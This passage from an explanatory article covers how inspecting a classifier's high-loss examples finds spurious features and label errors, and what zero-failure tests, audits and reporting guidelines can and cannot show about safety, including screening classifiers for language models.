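| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, no warning | Spurious feature, no warning | Spurious feature, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
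| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, feature attribution and concept activation made people slightly more doubtful of the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected it. Training-point ranking made people equally lukewarm about both classifiers.

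Other results are more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods when the spurious feature is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. Its classifiers had learned to rely on four spurious sounds. The method clearly identified three of them, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Pooling many explanations seems a sensible improvement on asking people to judge them one at a time, but this test covered only four sounds.

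### Checks that need no exceptions

If a feature always matches the label, you can test whether a classifier relies on it by creating examples where the two don't match. Erasing the codes from RVL-CDIP did this by removing the feature. *RadEdit* instead removed the real evidence from X-rays and kept the feature.

*RadEdit* also includes a case in which the spurious feature has no exceptions. A classifier learned to detect COVID-19 from X-rays in which every positive case came from one collection and every negative case from another. It could tell the collections apart by details such as the markers for left and right, and its accuracy on held-out images was 99.1%. When the researchers erased the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive X-rays, its accuracy on them was 5.5%. A second classifier, trained on positive and negative cases from a single collection, scored 74.4% on the original test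 and 76.0% on the edited images. Anyone who compared the two by held-out accuracy or loss would have chosen the first, even though it did far worse on the edited images.

You can also add the feature to images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues define a "spurious score" as the share of these images that switch to the class associated with the feature, counting only images the classifier didn't already assign to that class. If you paste a ruler into 100 photographs that the mushroom classifier classifies as edible, and it then classifies 90 of them as poisonous, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a classifier as relying on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class they tried.

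A feature can score low even though the classifier uses it, if other features carry the same information. When Alavi used eight marks instead of four, changing one of them rarely changed the prediction. Counting changed predictions revealed none of the marks in three of five runs, while measuring how far the logits moved revealed all eight. It is therefore better to record the change in the logits or the loss than only whether the prediction changed.

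Edits need a control, because almost any large change to an image can shift a classifier's prediction. One version of Alavi's method compares a classifier's mistakes with its most confident correct predictions, uses a language model to suggest what differs, and tests each suggestion by editing images. At first it also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. After Alavi used placebo edits as the standard of comparison, it confirmed no placebos. The edits can also fail to make the intended change. Only 14% to 43% of the computer-generated background changes that passed an automatic check changed the type of background.

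Reducing a classifier's reliance on one spurious feature can expose its reliance on another. In Alavi's photographs of birds, both the background and a watermark tended to match the label. Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, because the background had been helping the classifier on those images. After a fix, the validation examples therefore need to be ranked by loss and inspected again.

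All these edits require someone to suspect a feature first. For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose patterns from unlabelled training examples, so the proposals don't depend on the classifier's mistakes. Each pattern is a small program that checks text for a feature such as the word "never". When a pattern correlates with a label, another language model rewrites the text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure how the prediction changes. On MultiNLI, they confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of 10 patterns and RoBERTa, a related model, on 6, so a pattern can be present in the data without every classifier using it.

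Before any rewriting, though, *UNMASK* drops patterns that don't seem to affect predictions on examples where the pattern and label disagree. This step saves work, but it means the method again needs such examples. A pattern that always agrees with the label has none, so you would have to skip the step.

You can test a classifier on data from another source without first suspecting a particular feature. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 documents in the same categories from government archives and the web, most of them newer than anything in RVL-CDIP and none with its codes. Classifiers that use only the page image scored up to 28 points lower on these documents, while those that use only the text scored 3 to 4 points lower. The codes probably explain only part of the image classifiers' drop, since erasing them lowered those classifiers' scores by less than 5 points. A drop on new data shows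 that something the classifier learned doesn't carry over, but identifying it takes further work.

Data from another source can share the spurious feature. Other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the classifier might have the same high accuracy on their X-rays. To test it on untreated patients, who matter most, a developer would have to collect X-rays taken before treatment.

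## What the inspection can support in a safety assessment

If a classifier calls an X-ray healthy and a radiologist finds an untreated collapsed lung on it, that one image proves that the classifier can miss a collapsed lung, even though the image came from the top of a list that favours odd cases. But people who decide whether to use a classifier usually want to know that no serious failure remains. A list of examples can't prove this, because the claim also covers the images that aren't on the list.

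### What a test without failures shows

A test can at best put a limit on how common failures are. Suppose a mushroom classifier never calls a poisonous mushroom edible in a test on 10,000 photographs. If the true rate of this failure is p per photograph, the chance that n independent photographs contain none is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. The logarithm of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, so

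p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a test of 10,000 photographs with no dangerous mistakes puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such mistakes at about 0.03%. If people use the classifier a million times a day, that result is still compatible with up to about 300 dangerous mistakes a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would require about three million test photographs without a dangerous mistake.

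The figure of 300 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug developers apply the same rule, as regulators require, to side effects that nobody observed in a trial. It warns that the result can make a side effect look more common than it is.

Only the cases in a group count towards estimating the classifier's miss rate for that group. If 40 of the photographs show death caps and the classifier gets all 40 right, it could still miss up to about 7% of death caps. The hip-fracture classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested missed none of 192 moderately displaced fractures, but its true miss rate on them could still be as high as 1.6%, not much below its overall miss rate of 1.9%.

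The rule assumes that the cases are independent, and ten photographs of the same mushroom are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses this problem for tests of language models, where many test prompts are variations on a few templates. The usual correction is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of related cases in a cluster and ρ measures how strongly the results within a cluster agree, from 0 to 1. If the mushroom photographs come in clusters of ten and ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 photographs are worth about 5,300 independent ones, and the limit rises to 570 mistakes a day. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation.

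The limit also holds only if someone notices every failure. When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a check catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

If you read only the worst 100 of the 10,000 photographs and find no poisonous mushroom that the classifier called edible, you can't set n to 10,000, because you haven't checked the rest. You can't set n to 100 either, because the 100 aren't a random sample. In the earlier screening example, the first missed patient was in 61st place, so reading the top 60 would have found none of the 40 missed patients. A program can compare all 10,000 predictions with the recorded labels, but it will miss a failure if the recorded label is wrong in the same way as the prediction, as happens with systematic label errors.

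The classifier must also stay the same. With one failure in the test, the limit is about 4.7/n, or 470 mistakes a day. If a team fixes that failure, runs the same 10,000 photographs again and gets no failures, it can't claim a limit of 300 mistakes a day, because it changed the classifier to suit those photographs. It needs to test the changed classifier on new photographs.

A single failure proves that failures happen, but it can be evidence for either a higher or a lower failure rate. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test of 520 prompts. If no prompt leads to a harmful answer, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If exactly one does, the odds still shift towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, because a 1% rate would typically produce about five harmful answers. When the rates compared are 0.01% and 0.005%, a test with no harmful answers shifts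 the odds towards the lower rate by only about 3%, while one harmful answer almost doubles the odds of the higher rate. So the rarer a failure is, the more evidence a single confirmed example provides compared with a clean test of the same size.

Estimating a failure rate takes more data than putting an upper bound on it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for the conditions they will meet in use, gives the interval p ± z√(p/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of about 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,400 randomly chosen cases. The paper suggests adding simulated tests because labelling that many cases takes so long. It also points out that a team's existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of inputs in use.

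### When users submit something else

That mismatch can matter far more than the size of the test. Suppose none of the 10,000 mushroom photographs used a flash, the classifier labels every mushroom edible when the photograph used a flash, and users take 30% of their photographs with a flash. If a tenth of those show poisonous mushrooms, the classifier makes 30,000 dangerous mistakes a day, a hundred times the limit from the rule of three. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean test puts no limit on failures in use unless you can assume something about how the test inputs are related to the inputs in use.

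Classifiers trained on the scanned documents of RVL-CDIP, using only the page image, were 16 to 28 percentage points less accurate on 1,002 mostly newer documents that Larson and Leach collected from other sources. The error rate of one of these classifiers, DiT, rose from 7.2% on RVL-CDIP's held-out pages to 28.8% on the collected documents.

Accuracy on the held-out pages also ranked some classifiers in the wrong order. LayoutLMv3, which uses both image and text, beat the older LayoutLM on held-out pages (94.8% to 93.4%) but lost to it on the new documents (83.7% to 91.0%). Most of its errors on the new documents were on handwritten pages. In three training runs, it got only 16% to 31% of the 176 new handwritten pages right.

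Correcting the labels fixed most of this. When Larson and Leach retrained LayoutLMv3 on the corrected labels, its accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the new documents but only 2.7 on the held-out pages, so held-out accuracy alone would have badly understated the value of cleaning the labels. This is a good reason to look for wrong labels, but these corrections came from people who read the whole collection, and the high-loss list would have missed many of them.

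Some inputs that a classifier receives in use have no correct label. Larson and Leach collected another 2,915 documents, such as court filings and sheet music, that fit none of the 16 categories. One safeguard is to reject any document on which the classifier's confidence is low. Larson and Leach tested this by setting the threshold so that each of 13 classifiers accepted 95% of the new documents that did fit a category. The best classifier still accepted 59.5% of the documents that fit none.

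Hospitals have had similar problems. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes an outside evaluation of a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At the usual threshold, the model missed many cases yet raised many alarms. The paper also describes models for kidney injury whose probabilities became less accurate over the years, although the models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. A ranking measure such as the AUC would not have shown this change, but the average loss probably would have, because it depends on the probabilities themselves.

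If you know how the inputs will differ, you can adjust the error rate to match. The earlier classifier has an error rate of 13.5% on night images and 4.1% on day images. Its overall error rate is 6% when one image in five is taken at night, and would be about 9.7% if three in five of the users' images were. This adjustment works only for properties that someone has recorded.

It is safer to collect data where people will use the classifier. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* recommends that hospitals test on a representative local dataset and says that deliberately including difficult cases can reveal how a classifier fails. It is best to keep the difficult cases in a separate set, because mixing them in would distort the error rate.

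Someone who would benefit from a mistake can search for inputs that cause it, so the classifier may fail far more often on such inputs than on any random sample.

### Near-copies in the training data

Held-out examples can also be too much like the training data. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Some pairs are two scans of the same page, and others are the same form filled in twice, such as for two different purchase orders. For each test page, Larson and Leach took the ten training pages with the most similar embeddings, then compared the images and the text in detail. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches but missed about one in six true matches, so the real share is probably higher.

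The share varies from 2% of file folders to 82% of product specifications. The overall share was almost the same in the validation set (35.4%), so the duplicates are spread throughout the collection, and splitting the pages at random again wouldn't help. Avoiding the problem requires finding the near-copies and keeping each group of them on one side of the split.

Classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the test pages without a detected duplicate than on all test pages. LayoutLMv3's error rate rose from 5.2% to 7.0%. These pages don't seem inherently harder, because image models that had never trained on the collection scored about the same on them as on all test pages.

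If 35.2% of the 10,000 mushroom photographs had near-copies in the training set, only 6,480 would be new to the classifier. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 460 dangerous mistakes a day instead of 300. But this correction isn't always right. A company that receives the same suppliers' invoices every month will keep seeing near-copies of its training data, and a test set without any would make the classifier look worse than it will be in use.

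Near-copies of training pages also affect the high-loss list, because the classifier will usually give them a low loss. The product specifications may therefore seem to cause no trouble until another organisation uses the classifier on specifications with a different layout.

### Classifiers that screen messages for language models

Companies that run language models can use a second, smaller classifier to block dangerous requests or answers. Dangerous messages are rare, so a test set usually needs a much larger share of them than real use does. Here is an invented classifier that gets 99% of both kinds of message right:

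| | Test set | A million messages in use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Dangerous messages let through | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 10 | 9,999 |
| Share of blocked messages that are dangerous | 99% | 1% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. But a team that looked only at the test set might plan to review every blocked message by hand, and would then have to read about 10,000 messages a day, of which 99 would be dangerous.

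Wrong labels also distort the metrics more here than in the screening example, because the dangerous class is so rare. If people mistakenly mark one harmless message in a thousand as dangerous, a million messages will contain about 1,000 wrong labels, ten times the number of dangerous messages, and a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of only 9%. If the mistakes are scattered, sorting by loss should work very well, since reading the top 1,000 messages is far less work than checking all million.

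Whether a label is wrong depends on the labelling rule. Kaur points out that the measured rate of harmful answers depends partly on the scoring rule, since a strict judge that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate for the same model. Similarly, two teams could report different error rates for the same screening classifier because they defined "dangerous" differently.

It also matters whether a rate counts prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which 4 of 328 test prompts led to an answer that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Users receive answers, so the share of harmful answers is the more useful figure, and readers can't work it out from the share of prompts.

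Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages from real users. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This isn't surprising, since most users don't ask for anything harmful. The comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts resemble the dangerous messages that people send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such messages that could be used to find out.

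If a screening classifier caught all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.57%. At that rate, with 100 dangerous messages a day, it would miss fewer than one a day on average. This is a strong result if real dangerous messages are like the ones in AdvBench, but a team could conclude very little from it if they aren't. Whether they are alike is unknown, and matters more here than the number of prompts. A team could find out more by labelling a sample of real messages, including some that the classifier allowed, and sorting those by loss.

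### Loss and harm

The loss doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake causes. If the mushroom classifier calls a death cap edible with a probability of 55%, the loss is 0.80. If it calls an edible mushroom poisonous with a probability of 99.9%, the loss is 6.91, although this mistake is much less dangerous.

Metrics for groups have the same limitation. Two of the groups that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied had almost the same AUC, 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.77 for collapsed lungs without a chest drain. They considered the result for joint disease unlikely to matter in practice, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding, unlike an untreated collapsed lung. They also mention the medical rule of thumb that serious diseases are less common than mild ones, so mistakes may do the most harm in the groups with the fewest examples.

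*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, *Lancet Digital Health*, 2022) proposes ranking possible failures by a "risk priority number", which combines scores for how severe a failure is, how often it happens, and how likely someone is to notice it in time. In an audit of a hip-fracture classifier, the severity score ran from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death), and the frequency score from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditor left out the third score because hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures.

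You can sort the mistakes in a high-loss list by severity score first and loss second, which puts the death cap before the edible mushroom. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the risk priority number as a measure of safety or setting a threshold below which a risk is acceptable. The number is only useful for deciding what to look into first.

They also count a correct answer as an error if the classifier clearly reached it in a flawed way, because that makes later errors likely. A collapsed lung that the classifier recognised only by its chest drain would qualify. Its loss could be close to zero, and sorting by loss wouldn't reveal it, just as it wouldn't reveal any other spurious feature that has no exceptions in the held-out data.

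### Error inspection in audits and guidelines

In Liu and colleagues' proposal, reading errors is one part of the testing stage. Before it, the auditors define what the classifier is for and whom it could harm, list the ways it might fail, and collect the data and documents they need. Then they run three kinds of test:

- In exploratory error analysis, they go through the known false alarms and missed cases, looking for common features and for surprising mistakes, such as an obvious fracture that the classifier missed.
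- In subgroup testing, they measure performance on groups of patients or images, including groups that came up during the error analysis.
- In adversarial testing, they try worst-case inputs, real or simulated.

Finally, the auditors decide what to do about the risks. They can have a person check some or all of the classifier's answers, exclude certain patients, adjust the threshold or stop using the classifier. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance and withdrawing the classifier immediately if it falls below it.

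The hip-fracture audit shows how one kind of test can lead to another. The classifier's overall error rate was 2.5%. While reading its errors, the auditor noticed many hips with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. That prompted an extra round of labelling to find all such hips in the dataset, including those the classifier got right. The error rate on these abnormal hips was 50%.

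The auditor still recommended further monitoring, and excluding hips with deformities only if the monitoring confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues want any finding like this confirmed in a large enough sample.

Reporting guidelines for medical research also cover error analysis. Under item 19 of CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, researchers should describe any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors. The stated reason is that AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee and could be catastrophic at scale. Researchers who did no such analysis should explain why, so they can follow the guideline without examining any errors.

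*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a 2024 review, checked whether 65 trials reported 14 AI-specific items. The typical trial reported 86% of them, but error analysis was among the items reported relatively poorly. Only 20% of the trials stated the version of the algorithm. This is a problem for anyone using the results, because an error analysis applies only to the version the researchers tested.

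Regulation does not specify much of this. Liu and colleagues cite US guidance that requires developers of medical devices to describe the patients a device is for, which at least gives an auditor a population to compare the test data with. But a review from October 2026, *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, found no formal requirements for how often to audit a high-risk system in use, and no harmonised guidance on who should be on the audit team.

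### What a clean inspection is worth

People will sometimes read a few hundred examples and find nothing serious. Kaur's analysis offers a way to work out how reassuring this should be. Let q₁ be the chance that an inspection reports a serious failure when there is one, and q₀ the chance that it reports one when there isn't. A clean inspection multiplies the odds of a serious failure by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

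In Plumb and colleagues' tests of slice discovery on photographs, the best method found about half of the failing groups. Suppose your inspection also has a 50% chance of detecting a serious failure (q₁ = 0.5) and never raises a false alarm. If you put the chance of a serious failure at 50% beforehand, a clean inspection should lower your estimate to 33%. If the inspection raises a false alarm 20% of the time when there is no serious failure, your estimate should fall only to 38%.

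Few teams know their own q₁. Kaur recommends measuring it on a model that is known to have the problem. To do this for a classifier, you could copy the training data, give wrong labels to one group of images, and train a second classifier on the result. You could then ask colleagues who don't know about the change to inspect the second classifier's mistakes. If three out of ten find the group, q₁ is roughly 0.3 for failures of that kind, though subtler failures would be harder to find.

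Inspection is more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none. It is also quick, since reading 100 examples at Ng's pace of a minute each takes less than two hours. By Kaur's figures, you would need 29,956 test cases to have less than a 5% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. Checking that many at the same pace would take about 500 hours. If you find a serious failure in the first 100 examples, you can fix it before starting the longer check.

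Inspection can also find failures that nobody thought to test for. With both the chest drains and the abnormal hips, someone who knew the subject found the problem by reading the errors and recognising a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a simple clustering algorithm could separate many of the collapsed lungs with drains from those without. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of the X-rays had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many. But someone still had to look at the X-rays to see that the difference was a drain.

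An inspection can miss a rare group. If a mistake on such a group could kill someone, it is worth deliberately collecting more of its cases, whatever the high-loss list shows.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What inspecting high-loss examples contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier can make this serious mistake | One confirmed example | Can prove the claim |
| A certain share of the labels are wrong | A careful review of a random sample, or of every label | Finds many wrong labels quickly, which gives a minimum |
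| The classifier does worse on a certain group | New cases from inside and outside the group, with enough of each | Suggests which group to test |
| The classifier relies on a spurious feature | Cases in which the feature and the label disagree, made by editing if necessary | Can suggest the feature if the held-out data contain exceptions |
| The classifier will work at a new site | Labelled cases from that site | Shows what goes wrong there, if the list comes from those cases |
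| A serious failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 independent cases that represent real use, with no failures | Can uncover failures and faulty labels, but can't establish the rate |
| The remaining mistakes do acceptably little harm | Failure rates, the severity of each kind of mistake, and the chance that someone catches it | Supplies real mistakes for experts to judge |
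| No serious failure remains | No finite test can prove this | Can disprove the claim with one example |
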